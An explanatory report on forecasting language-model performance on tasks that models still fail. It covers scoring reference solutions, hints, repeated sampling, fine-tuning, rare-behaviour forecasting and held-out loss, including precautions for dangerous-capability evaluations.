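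### No early signal of its own

Seven of Ruan's eight inputs are pass-fail scores. The eighth, TruthfulQA, measures how much of the probability on the listed answers goes to the true ones, but only for its own questions. The components can show that models are becoming more capable in general while the target score is still zero, but not whether the correct answer to the target task is becoming more likely.

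The method therefore supplies a link to the target task only if some models have already passed it. If every model in the pool fails, the curve is as poorly constrained as one fitted to a ladder of models that all score at the floor. When Ruan and colleagues extended their tests to harder benchmarks in September 2024, they left out IFEval and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, because the existing open models showed no meaningful performance on them.

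Forecasters can add the missing signal by measuring answer likelihood on the target task and using the pooled models only to convert that likelihood into a score. Marin did this with outside models in its Delphi forecast.

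## Scoring the likelihood of a reference solution on open-ended tasks

On an open-ended task, such as proving a theorem or repairing a program, the final answer is often a small part of what the model has to write, alongside pages of reasoning or a long series of commands. Evaluators can still measure the likelihood the model assigns to a whole *reference solution*, a worked solution known to be correct.

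### The procedure

The evaluator first needs at least one correct solution per task. GSM8K comes with step-by-step solutions. For other tasks, experts can write them, or the evaluator can sample from a stronger model and keep the solutions that a grader accepts. For AIME and for 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, van Adrichem and colleagues sampled from frontier models until they had ten correct solutions per problem. Sampling doesn't help with tasks that every model fails, so they left out exam questions for which they could not generate a correct solution.

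The evaluator then scores each solution with each model by teacher forcing, always after the same prompt. It divides the total log probability by the solution's length in tokens, or in bytes if the models have different tokenizers. Length matters far more here than for short answers. If a model assigns each token a probability of 0.9, a 100-token solution has a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and a 300-token solution about 2 in 100 trillion.

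Scoring is fast because the model doesn't have to generate a solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) needed less than five minutes per evaluation, while generating one set of answers to 100 problems took about two hours. But scoring requires the model's probabilities for text it didn't generate, and outside evaluators often can't get these for closed models.

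Finally, the evaluator fits a curve that maps the score to the pass rate on tasks where some models succeed, as in the second stage of a two-stage forecast.

### One solution out of many

A model passes if it writes any correct solution, so its pass rate is a sum:

pass rate = p(solution 1) + p(solution 2) + p(solution 3) + …

The pass rate is the sum of the probabilities of all correct solutions, so the probability of the reference solution alone is a lower bound, and usually a very loose one. A 200-token solution whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of about 7 in 10 billion. But if there are 100 million correct solutions, each equally likely, the model succeeds about 7% of the time. That many solutions is plausible, since an argument with 27 places where either of two wordings works has 134 million correct versions.

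The bound holds only for the raw probability, and only if the model answers the same prompt by sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unaltered. Many evaluations use a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens. The length-normalised score isn't a bound, but it can still predict success.

The gap between the bound and the true pass rate can also differ between models. Suppose further training changes a model's writing style, and the model's typical probability per token on the reference drops from 0.9 to 0.85. The 200-token solution becomes about 90,000 times less likely, even if the model now solves the task more often.

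### The golden solution as a last resort

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Google DeepMind, 2024) tested agents, which are language models that can run commands and use tools. It used the raw probability to get an estimate even for tasks that an agent never completed. If all direct attempts failed and methods based on partial progress gave no estimate, the researchers used a *golden solution*, a human-written sequence of actions that completes the task.

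They estimated the agent's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in those actions, including the notes the agent writes to itself as it works. Tool outputs don't count towards the product, because the agent doesn't write them and they only provide context for its next action.

On long tasks, this estimate is too loose to use. If a golden solution has 30 actions of 40 tokens each, and a model gives every token a probability of 0.95, the product is about 2 in 10^27. The true success rate is about 2 in a million if each action has five equally likely correct versions, and about 4% if each has seven. No evaluator can count the alternatives that precisely, and an agent can often take the steps in another order or solve the task a different way.

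The estimate may thus be too low by many orders of magnitude, and the evaluator can't tell by how many. A high value would be good evidence that the agent can do the task, but a tiny value is almost no evidence that it can't, so it doesn't support a decision that a model is safe.

### Learning the gap from data

The alternative is to let data show how the pass rate relates to the likelihood of the reference. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, did this for Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and many public checkpoints. They sampled answers to 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, at a temperature of 1, and fitted

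−log(pass@k) = ξ + K · [−log(gold likelihood)]^κ

The gold likelihood is the average probability the model assigns to the benchmark's own solutions. The constants ξ, K and κ are fitted separately for each number of attempts k. If ξ is 0 and both K and κ are 1, pass@1 equals the gold likelihood, as if no other solution existed. A smaller K raises the predicted pass rate to account for other correct solutions. For example, with a hypothetical K of 0.2 and the other constants unchanged, a gold likelihood of 2 in a billion corresponds to a pass rate of about 2%.

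They backtested the law by fitting it to checkpoints that used less compute and predicting the results of the 12-billion-parameter model, which used 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. On GSM8K, the constants barely changed even when the fit stopped at checkpoints with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The constants of a law based on compute alone settled only when the fit included checkpoints within a factor of roughly 100 of the target's compute.

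That stability did not make the forecasts clearly better. The two laws had similar errors, with the gold-likelihood law slightly more accurate for small k and slightly less accurate for large k. At k = 1, the compute law's error levelled off at about 10% of −log(pass@k), enough to forecast a true pass rate of 2% as 1.4% or 3.0%. On MATH, the exponent κ was stable over only about two orders of magnitude of compute, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why the benchmarks differ.

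The law also takes the large model's own gold likelihood as an input, so the backtest checks the link from likelihood to success but not how well anyone could predict that likelihood before training. As in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, the smaller models must also succeed at least occasionally, and seeing a success can take thousands of samples per problem.

Schaeffer and colleagues say it is not obvious why the likelihood of one particular solution tracks the pass rate so closely when there are probably exponentially many valid solutions. A plausible reason is that all their models come from one family and were trained on the same text. As these models improve, the other correct solutions probably become likelier along with the reference, so the gap between the reference's likelihood and the pass rate changes smoothly. This may not hold across models from different developers.

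### Unfamiliar style and easy tokens

A correct solution can be a poor reference if its style is unlike the text the model was trained on. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, using a 1-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. When the model's loss on the reference text was low, it improved smoothly during training, but when it was high, it was at least as noisy as accuracy.

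Replacing the benchmarks' own solutions with reasoning written by a frontier model reduced the small model's loss by an average of 74.7% across five benchmarks. An earlier set of reference solutions contained stock phrases such as "I hope it is correct", which rarely appear in training text and made the score less useful.

The reference solution has to be correct and written in a style familiar to the small model. A low loss is not enough, because the text with the lowest loss is whatever the small model would have written itself, and we would learn nothing about the task by scoring it.

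Even in a well-chosen solution, most tokens are routine words and symbols, and only a few carry the reasoning. An average over all of them can point the wrong way, as in this invented 200-token solution:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of 190 routine tokens | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Probability of each of 10 decisive tokens | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Average loss over all tokens (nats) | 0.169 | 0.182 |
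| Average loss over decisive tokens (nats) | 3.00 | 1.20 |

Model A has the lower overall loss because it predicts the style better, but Model B gives each decisive token six times the probability that Model A does and is much more likely to find the solution.

Koh and colleagues deal with this in their method, rBridge, by multiplying the loss on each token by the probability that the frontier model gave it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Tokens that the frontier model was unsure about count for less. This should also reduce the problem of multiple solutions, because a strong model is often unsure at points where several continuations would work. But it is also confident about many routine tokens, and those keep their high weights.

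The rBridge study compared a 1-billion-parameter model with models of 13 and 32 billion parameters at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens of the same data. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the small model's accuracy drifted down as the large models improved, while its loss on reference solutions fell smoothly. For the 13-billion-parameter model, rBridge gave the best result in 10 of 12 comparisons with other metrics. Its error on held-out data, averaged over the benchmarks, was between 1.3 and 1.5 points, depending on the setting.

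Those errors are small partly because the test was easy. Koh and colleagues used cross-validation, so most held-out points lay between points used in the fit. They also applied a curve fitted on one training dataset to a second dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter target, and the errors stayed low. This second test is closer to a real forecast, though it covers only one new dataset.

Olmo 3, an open model family, has a test suite that works on the same principle and reports bits per byte on reference answers.

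### Ranking models from different families

Evidence on whether the likelihood of reference solutions can rank different developers' models looks contradictory. Patel and colleagues got good rankings with this method, while van Adrichem and colleagues got poor ones.

Patel and colleagues studied 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks. They took reference solutions from three strong open models and deliberately kept the solutions that ended in a wrong answer. They scored only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which worked better than scoring the whole solution.

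At each token they recorded ten statistics. Some depend on the loss, while others indicate only whether the reference token was the model's top prediction or among its top five. They averaged each statistic in eight ways, for example with extra weight on rare tokens, which produced 80 scores per model and benchmark. They then trained a ranker on four benchmarks to combine the 80 scores, and tested it on the other two. Its rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

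The 0.36 they report for cross-entropy loss comes from ordinary web text, so the two numbers aren't a comparison of two ways of scoring the same solutions. The correlation was 0.54 with a single score in place of the trained combination, and 0.33 for rBridge. On one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, they also report plain loss on the reference solutions. Its correlation (ignoring the sign, since lower loss is better) was 0.27, compared with 0.52 for loss on web text.

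Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a harder case, using seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME and seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. To establish the true order, they sampled 4,096 answers per AIME problem and 1,024 per Humanity's Last Exam question from each model. They then ranked the models by plain loss on the reference solutions and measured agreement with the true order using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

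| Study | Score | Models | Agreement with true order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Trained combination of 80 scores | 18 reasoning models | Spearman 0.81 |
| Patel and colleagues | Best single score | Same 18 | Spearman 0.54 |
| Patel and colleagues | Loss on web text | Same 18 | Spearman 0.36 |
| Patel and colleagues | rBridge | Same 18 | Spearman 0.33 |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Plain loss on solutions | 7 near zero on AIME | Kendall 0.33 |
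| van Adrichem and colleagues | Plain loss on solutions | 7 near zero on Humanity's Last Exam | Kendall −0.05 |

Seven models make 21 pairs. A tau of 0.33 means that 14 pairs are in the right order and 7 are in the wrong order, while a tau of −0.05 means that 10 are right and 11 are wrong. A random order would do at least as well as the AIME result about one time in five, so neither result is enough to tell whether the loss carried any information about the ranking.

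Much of the conflict arises because the two studies report different correlation measures and the 0.81 comes from a trained combination, which van Adrichem and colleagues did not test. Kendall's tau is usually smaller than Spearman's correlation for the same data, and a tau of 0.33 typically corresponds to a Spearman correlation of nearly 0.5. Plain loss on AIME therefore did about as well as the single scores in the other study. Both studies suggest that a single loss figure ranks models from different families poorly.

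The range of ability also differs widely. The six Qwen3 models in Patel's study score from 13% to 75% on van Adrichem's version of AIME. A rough measure can rank models that are tens of points apart, but ranking models within one point of each other requires a far more precise one.

The true order of models on Humanity's Last Exam is also a strange target for prediction. Qwen2.5's 32-billion-parameter model scored 2.4%, just below the 2.6% of the same family's 1.5-billion-parameter model. Any measure of general ability would probably rank the larger model higher, which would count as an error. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that ranking models by pass@50 and by pass rate gave the same order on AIME but almost unrelated orders on Humanity's Last Exam (a tau of 0.05). Scores this close to zero may depend more on how a model guesses than on how well it reasons.

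Their solutions may also have made the loss less informative. They wanted to use the solutions as hints, so they had a model rewrite each one to stop before the final answer. The loss therefore covers the reasoning but not the result.

The ranker achieved this high correlation after learning from other benchmarks where the models' scores were already known. When Patel and colleagues gave it only one such benchmark, the average correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models it could learn from. A shared style may also have helped some models, since half of the 18 belong to the Qwen3 family or build on it, and one of the three models that wrote the solutions is related to Qwen3.

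The best score also depended on the models. For the 18 reasoning models, the most useful single score gave extra weight to rare tokens, such as technical terms and key numbers. For the models of 4 to 90 million parameters that Patel and colleagues used to rank training datasets, the best score gave extra weight to common tokens and measured whether the reference token was among the top five. This score ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Models that small probably can't predict the decisive tokens at all, so they differ mainly on common ones.

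Forecasts based on the likelihood of reference solutions are most trustworthy within one model ladder, where the data and training recipe stay the same. Across model families, a trained combination is worth trying if the models have known scores on several similar benchmarks. Plain loss is a poor basis for judging which of two models from different developers is closer to success when both score near zero.

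### Post-training and hidden reasoning

Post-training is a large part of why model families are hard to compare. It rewards a model for particular ways of answering, which makes other ways less likely. This is consistent with the earlier retest on chat models, where bits per byte followed model size much less cleanly than on Delphi.

If every model gets the same post-training, the fitted curve may account for its effect. When Koh and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter checkpoints on example answers, the small model's rBridge score still predicted their results about as well as before. The forecast can go wrong when post-training differs between the fitted models and the forecast one. An evaluator can check for this by scoring solutions from several authors. If a model ranks first on one author's solutions and last on another's, the score mostly measures style.

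Models that reason at length before answering pose another problem. Scoring a solution placed directly after the question measures how likely the model is to write it without reasoning first. The model may give the solution a low probability because it never answers that early, even if it would solve the problem after several thousand tokens of reasoning.

The evaluator could let the model reason first and then score the reference solution, averaging over many samples. But the solution will be likely only in the samples where the reasoning went well. If that happens once in 10,000 attempts, the evaluator needs about as many samples as for measuring the pass rate directly. Using another model's full reasoning as the reference, as Patel and colleagues did, avoids the need for so many samples but brings back the problem of style.

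### Leaked solutions

A model trained on the reference solution can give it a high probability without being able to solve the problem. How much this distorts the score depends on how the evaluator averages across problems. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for gold likelihood averages the probabilities themselves. Suppose a model gives each of 128 solutions a probability of about 2 in a billion, then memorises one of them perfectly. The average rises to 1 in 128, and −log(gold likelihood) drops from 20 to about 4.9. If the evaluator averaged the log probabilities instead, memorising that solution would change the result by less than 1%.

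The same property matters even without a leak, because short and easy solutions dominate an average of raw probabilities. Raising one solution's probability from 10^−30 to 10^−20 has no visible effect on the average when another solution's probability is 10^−5. The average would therefore not show progress on the hard problems, which a safety evaluator may care about most.

To check whether reference solutions leaked into the training data, the evaluator can reword the solutions or change the numbers in the problems. A memorised solution should then lose far more likelihood than one whose reasoning the model can follow. Problems written after the training data was collected are safer still, as long as their solutions stay private.

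### Hazardous tasks

Reference solutions are harder to justify for dangerous capabilities. A complete, correct answer to a question about a hazardous task is a set of instructions for doing it, though the question alone may reveal little. Few experts can write such an answer, someone has to verify it, and a leak would do harm as well as spoil the test. The evaluator also has to run every model on the full text, so the computers that run those models need the same protection as the file.

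One way to limit the risk is to let a single secure group hold the solutions and release only the scores. Another is to score a few short, decisive passages instead of the whole solution, which leaves less to steal but gives a noisier measurement.

Evaluators can also use harmless stand-in tasks that require similar skills without the dangerous content. A routine laboratory procedure could replace a hazardous one, and a training exercise on deliberately flawed software could replace an attack on a real system. Evaluators can also measure pass rates freely on these tasks and fit the curve relating likelihood to success.

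That curve may not carry over to the hazardous task. If the developer removed hazardous text from the training data, the model may do well on the stand-in but badly on the real task. Safety training can also distort the comparison, because a model that has learned to refuse will give the opening words of a hazardous solution a very low probability even if it could complete the rest. Scoring a version of the model without safety training avoids this distortion. If only the released version is available, the evaluator can leave the first few tokens out of the score.

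Before relying on stand-ins, the evaluator should score a small set of real solutions under secure conditions on several models from the ladder. If likelihood on the stand-ins and on the real solutions rises together across these models, the evaluator can use the stand-ins for most routine testing. If the two diverge, a forecast based on the stand-ins predicts a different ability.

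## Hints, repeated attempts and fine-tuning for tasks that models still fail

If every model fails a task, nobody can fit the curve that converts likelihood into a pass rate. An evaluator can get some passes by giving the models part of the solution, letting them try thousands of times, or training them briefly on the task. All three methods produce scores above zero in the pass-fail metric itself, but they usually take far more compute than scoring a reference solution by teacher forcing.

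### Three kinds of hint

Van Adrichem and colleagues turn a benchmark into a series of easier versions by varying a hint level, H. At H = 0 the model takes the original test, and higher values give it more help. They tried three kinds of hint:

- *Truncation* puts the opening of a reference solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3 the model sees the first 30% and has to continue from there.
- *Masking* puts the whole solution in the prompt but blanks out randomly chosen words. At H = 0.3 the model sees 30% of the words.
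- *Logit mixing* uses a stronger model as a teacher. Logits are the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token and then converts into probabilities. The evaluator multiplies the teacher's logits by H, adds them to the tested model's logits and samples the next token from the result.

In an invented example of logit mixing, the tested model chooses between two tokens. It gives the right one a logit of 1 and the wrong one a logit of 3, so it picks the right one 12% of the time. The teacher's logits are 4 and 1. At H = 0.5, adding H times the teacher's logits to the tested model's gives 3 and 3.5, which raises the chance of the right token to 38%. At H = 1, the chance is 73%.

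The researchers searched their 2,360 rewritten solutions for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam and found only six that still stated the final answer, which a model could have copied.

Scores rose smoothly with the hint level, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. With half the words visible, every Delphi model of 9 × 10^18 FLOP or more scored above 7% on GSM8K, including those that scored at the floor without hints.

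### From hinted scores to a forecast

One formula describes all the scores, with and without hints:

accuracy(C, H) = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of parameter count for families that don't form a compute ladder, and σ is the standard sigmoid. A and L are the upper and lower ends of the S-curve (L is not a loss here). The score stays at the floor F until the S-curve rises above it. In the formula, hints can substitute for compute because both enter the same sum. Raising H by one has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁.

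The table shows an invented case with F = 0, L = 0, A = 1, β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −36.

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.06% | 1.1% | 18% |
| 10^20 | 0.25% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 10^21 | 1.1% | 18% | 82% |
| 10^23 | 18% | 82% | 99% |

A forecaster who has only the first three models learns little from their scores without hints. But the scores with hints show the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, and that raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as a hundredfold increase. These scores determine all three β constants. The forecaster can then set H to zero to forecast the result on the original test. For the 10^23 model, the forecast is 18%.

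The weak point is the assumption that hints substitute for compute at the same rate at every model scale, which fails if small models can't use a hint that helps larger ones. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% under truncation, even when the prompt contained the whole solution except the answer. Logit mixing helps weak models more than truncation does because it steers each token directly.

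### How accurate the hinted forecasts were

For logit mixing on Delphi, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reference solution in its prompt. The formula, fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP, forecast the 10^23 FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, while the ordinary sigmoid was off by 13. Across nine different sets of small models, the hinted forecast's error averaged 3.3 points and never exceeded 6.6.

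This accuracy depended on training most of the small models three times with different random seeds and averaging the scores. With one seed per compute budget, the mean error was 10.2 points. Forecasters should therefore plan to train each small model several times, which takes little compute compared with the large run.

Masking and truncation need no teacher, so van Adrichem and colleagues could also try them on four families of chat models. They averaged the two methods' forecasts. Hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and these families on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam.

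The 21 points are easy to beat, since scores near zero barely constrain the ordinary sigmoid. An error of a few points can also be large relative to the score. On AIME, the hinted forecast for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, made from the two smallest models, was off by 3 points, a quarter of the true value. In extrapolations beyond ten times the compute on Delphi, forecasts from masking alone were much too low and those from truncation alone were much too high, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled.

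Delphi is also the only true model ladder among the five families. The chat models may differ in training as well as size, so the researchers can't tell how much of the error comes from the method. With logit mixing, smaller models in one of these families, Qwen2.5, scored higher than larger ones at intermediate hint levels. When a model's own logits are nearly equal, the teacher's logits easily outweigh them, so the smaller models in effect got a stronger hint. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely fixed this, but the researchers chose that correction after seeing the problem.

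A hint is useful for forecasting only if it helps better models more, and some hints make a test easier without doing so. For example, if the evaluator gives the right answer with probability H, a model's score becomes H + (1 − H) × its original score. Two models that both started at zero then score the same at every hint level, even if one is much closer to success.

Hints can also help distinguish between models whose pass rates are all near zero. With one hinted attempt per problem, the researchers ranked seven such models as accurately as with about five ordinary attempts on AIME and six on Humanity's Last Exam. Ranking the models by plain loss on the reference solutions was less accurate.

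These methods all require verified solutions, and none of the tests used a hazardous task or an agent. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that a hint for an agent could replay part of a successful run and let the model finish the task.

### Starting an agent at the decisive step

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA used a similar approach in *Before They Can Solve* to find out which base models would become good coding agents after post-training. Running the base models on the full task doesn't show this, because most can't operate the tools. Of six base models they ran on SWE-bench Verified, five solved nothing. The sixth solved 20.2%, but its post-trained version ranked only fourth of the six.

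They therefore replayed successful runs by stronger agents and reran the task's tests on the code at different points to find the *decisive step*, the first step after which the tests pass. They then gave each base model the record of everything before that step and took three measurements. The table shows how well each measurement predicted the ranking of ten base models by the later SWE-bench Verified scores of their post-trained versions. The replayed runs came from a different benchmark, DeepSWE.

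| Measurement at the decisive step | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Bits per byte on the stronger agent's action | 0.96 |
| Choosing that action over three that fail the tests | 0.87 |
| At least one pass in 32 sampled continuations | 0.95 |

Correlations for ordinary coding tests of the same base models ranged from −0.39 for HumanEval to 0.83 for RepoBench, which tests code completion within larger projects. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.87 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.97, so the advantage over RepoBench is uncertain.

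The likelihood measurement, which takes little compute, did as well here as sampling. Plain loss gave poor rankings on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, but this comparison was easier because the post-trained scores ranged from 39% to 81%. Yu and colleagues also left the formatting of tool calls out of the score and measured only the action that solved the task. Measuring every step lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.92.

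These results rank models but don't forecast their scores, and they concern what post-training will bring out, not what more compute will add. Different developers post-trained the ten models, so the researchers gave three of the base models identical fine-tuning as a check. The three ranked in the same order as their public versions, which would happen by chance one time in six.

When the servers were overloaded, failed requests looked the same as failed attempts, and one model scored zero. It scored 34.7% on a clean rerun. The same problem could affect any pass-fail test.

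### Thousands of attempts

Repeated attempts require a reliable way to check answers, but no reference solution. By the pass@k formula, a model with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 attempts (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999) for a 95% chance of at least one success.

To estimate the average pass rate on a 200-question test, the evaluator can spread the 30,000 attempts across the questions, 150 each, but estimating the rate for each question separately takes 30,000 attempts per question. One success gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Even ten successes, which would take about 100,000 attempts, leave an uncertainty of roughly a third in either direction.

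Making many attempts at a task is affordable for short answers but not for long agent tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber-range test, which can use up to 100 million tokens, costs $3,000 to $5,000. At those prices, 30,000 attempts would cost at least $90 million.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, use a method called PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until r of them pass or it has made 100,000 attempts. They set r to 1 or 2, so easier questions need fewer attempts. If r passes take K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. When successes are rare, this estimate is too high on average, by a factor of about two when r is 2. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias, but r must be at least 2.

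Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. Within each series, they used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the pass rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They fitted the curve exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters, both to the whole test and to each question separately. Krajewski and colleagues later fitted a curve of the same shape, using compute instead of parameters.

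| Test and training data | Actual pass rate | One curve for the test | One curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% is the relative error of the per-question forecast in the first row, while the per-question forecast in the last row was off by 19%. All four are short extrapolations because the large model used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

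The small models rarely or never passed the hardest questions. For these, Hu and colleagues predicted the loss on the correct answer and converted it into a pass rate using the relationship they had measured on easier questions, so even this method relied partly on likelihood.

PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses far outnumber the rare real successes. Even when small models' success rates can be measured, the forecast can be wrong. On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in the prompt, performance improved faster and faster as models grew, so a curve fitted to the small models would have underestimated how well larger models do. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models still scored zero after 100,000 attempts per question.

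Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may have several methods for solving a task, and that a faster-improving method takes over as models grow. Their evidence is that a curve based on two methods fits the data better, but this doesn't show that the methods exist.

### Why extra attempts help less than expected

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every issue had a pass rate of 15.9%, the model would have solved 97% with 20 attempts each.

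Brown's results often followed a power law in the number of attempts k, −log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why. On a single problem with pass rate p, −log(pass@k) is roughly (1 − p)^k for large k, which falls much faster than a power law. But a test usually includes some problems with tiny pass rates, and these keep the average from falling that fast long after the model has solved the rest.

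The average provably follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems with pass rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. With b = 0.5, for example, about a third as many problems have pass rates below 1 in 10,000 as below 1 in 1,000.

This also reduces the computation needed to forecast the effect of more attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution of pass rates to the number of successes on each problem, including zeros, and calculate pass@k from it. On simulated data, their method estimated b with about a tenth of the error of a standard fit, or matched that fit's accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. If every attempt on every problem fails, though, any distribution of sufficiently small pass rates fits the data.

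A curve of success against the number of attempts, k, describes one model and doesn't forecast the next model's success. Van Adrichem and colleagues combined attempts with scale by treating log₂ k as a hint level, so each doubling of attempts counts as one more unit of help. This method generally beat the ordinary sigmoid but did worse than the average of masking and truncation.

### Rare behaviours in one model

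A model that never did something harmful in testing may still do it after release, once millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts whether this will happen from the probability that each test query produces the behaviour. The method uses the ten queries with the highest probabilities to extrapolate how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

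In their formula, the negative logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The negative logarithm then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Each further tenfold increase in queries cuts it by another third, which gives a probability of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

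In tests on requests for harmful information, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so a few forecasts must have been off by far more.

Most of these tests used the likelihood of one specified output, which takes a single pass through the model. Jones and colleagues had to generate 100 to 500 answers for each of 10,000 queries, at least a million in all, to count any output that contained the key information. Pernice and Aranguri reduced the compute needed to estimate a rare behaviour's rate in a small model by a factor of up to 30. They mixed the model's logits with those of a variant in which the behaviour is common, then extrapolated back to the original model.

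Both methods are useful when a model already has an ability but seldom shows it, for example because it has learned to refuse. They don't forecast how a larger model will perform.

### Fine-tuning on the task

Fine-tuning means training a finished model or a checkpoint a little further, here on examples of the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it lets weaker models leave the floor, and that more examples move the starting point to still weaker models. They describe this with two formulas:

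accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k · (log D)^α + C

L is the loss on ordinary training text, B is the lowest score and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The score stays at B until L drops below E, then rises linearly as L falls. The remaining constants are fitted. To forecast when a model will succeed from a prompt alone, the researchers set D to the number of worked examples in the prompt.

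Suppose models rise above the floor at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 400 examples, 2.3 after 1,600 and 2.4 after 6,400. With α = 1, each fourfold cut in examples lowers this threshold by 0.1, so a prompt with six examples should start to work at a loss of 1.90. With α = 2, a curve through the same first and last points passes within 0.01 of the middle one but puts the six-example threshold at 2.04. Results from small amounts of data are the most useful for telling such curves apart, so Snell and colleagues concentrated on the smallest sets that still raised some checkpoints above the floor, often a few hundred examples.

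They used intermediate checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Models of different sizes with the same loss behaved alike even after fine-tuning, so checkpoints from a single training run can supply the data. The forecast threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical. In some cases the forecast worked with models trained on a quarter of the compute needed to do better than guessing.

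On the invented loss curve from the earlier threshold example, an error of 0.1 nats changes the predicted compute by a factor of nearly four, as much as the longest extrapolation in the study. Snell and colleagues report a probability distribution with a fairly long tail alongside their single estimate. The method is meant to predict only when the score will rise above its floor, not how fast it will improve afterwards.

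### Costs, and use on hazardous tasks

The table compares the work for one model on an imaginary test of 200 problems with 1,000-token answers.

| Method | Tokens | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 0.2 million scored | A solution to each problem |
| Hints, 11 levels with 10 attempts each | 22 million generated | A solution to each problem |
| Attempts, to detect an average pass rate of 1 in 10,000 | 30 million generated | A reliable grader |
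| Attempts, to detect that rate on each problem | 6 billion generated | A reliable grader |
| Fine-tuning on six sets of 200 to 6,400 examples | 12.6 million trained on, 1.2 million generated | 6,400 further solved examples and access to the weights |

Hints and fine-tuning also need a grader. A hinted test uses the same solutions as teacher forcing, so an evaluator who has those solutions can measure their likelihood under every model and run the hinted test on a few of the models.

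On a hazardous task, each method creates something that needs protection. Hints put parts of a dangerous solution into prompts. Repeated attempts don't require a solution written in advance, but every success produces one. Fine-tuning produces a model that is better at the task than the original, and collecting hundreds of solved examples to train it may be the most dangerous step. But fine-tuning also shows directly what someone with access to the weights could achieve with the same data, which a safety evaluator may need to know anyway.

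## Held-out loss on text from a hazardous field

An evaluator can also measure a model's loss on existing writing from the field, such as research papers and textbooks. This requires no worked solutions or grader, and nobody has to produce a dangerous answer. It also works for models that fail every task. But this loss is less directly related to the task than loss on a reference solution, because it measures how well the model predicts the field's writing rather than whether it can do the work.

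### Building the measure

The documents should match the capability closely. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmark scores with bits per character, which is nearly the same as bits per byte for English prose. For MMLU, the correlation was −0.89 with loss on web pages and −0.93 with loss on textbooks. On a test where models solve school mathematics problems by writing programs, loss on a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers correlated with scores more strongly than loss on either alone. If a hazardous task needs both biology and programming, the collection should cover both. It doesn't need to include dangerous instructions, since papers on neighbouring topics use much of the same vocabulary and concepts.

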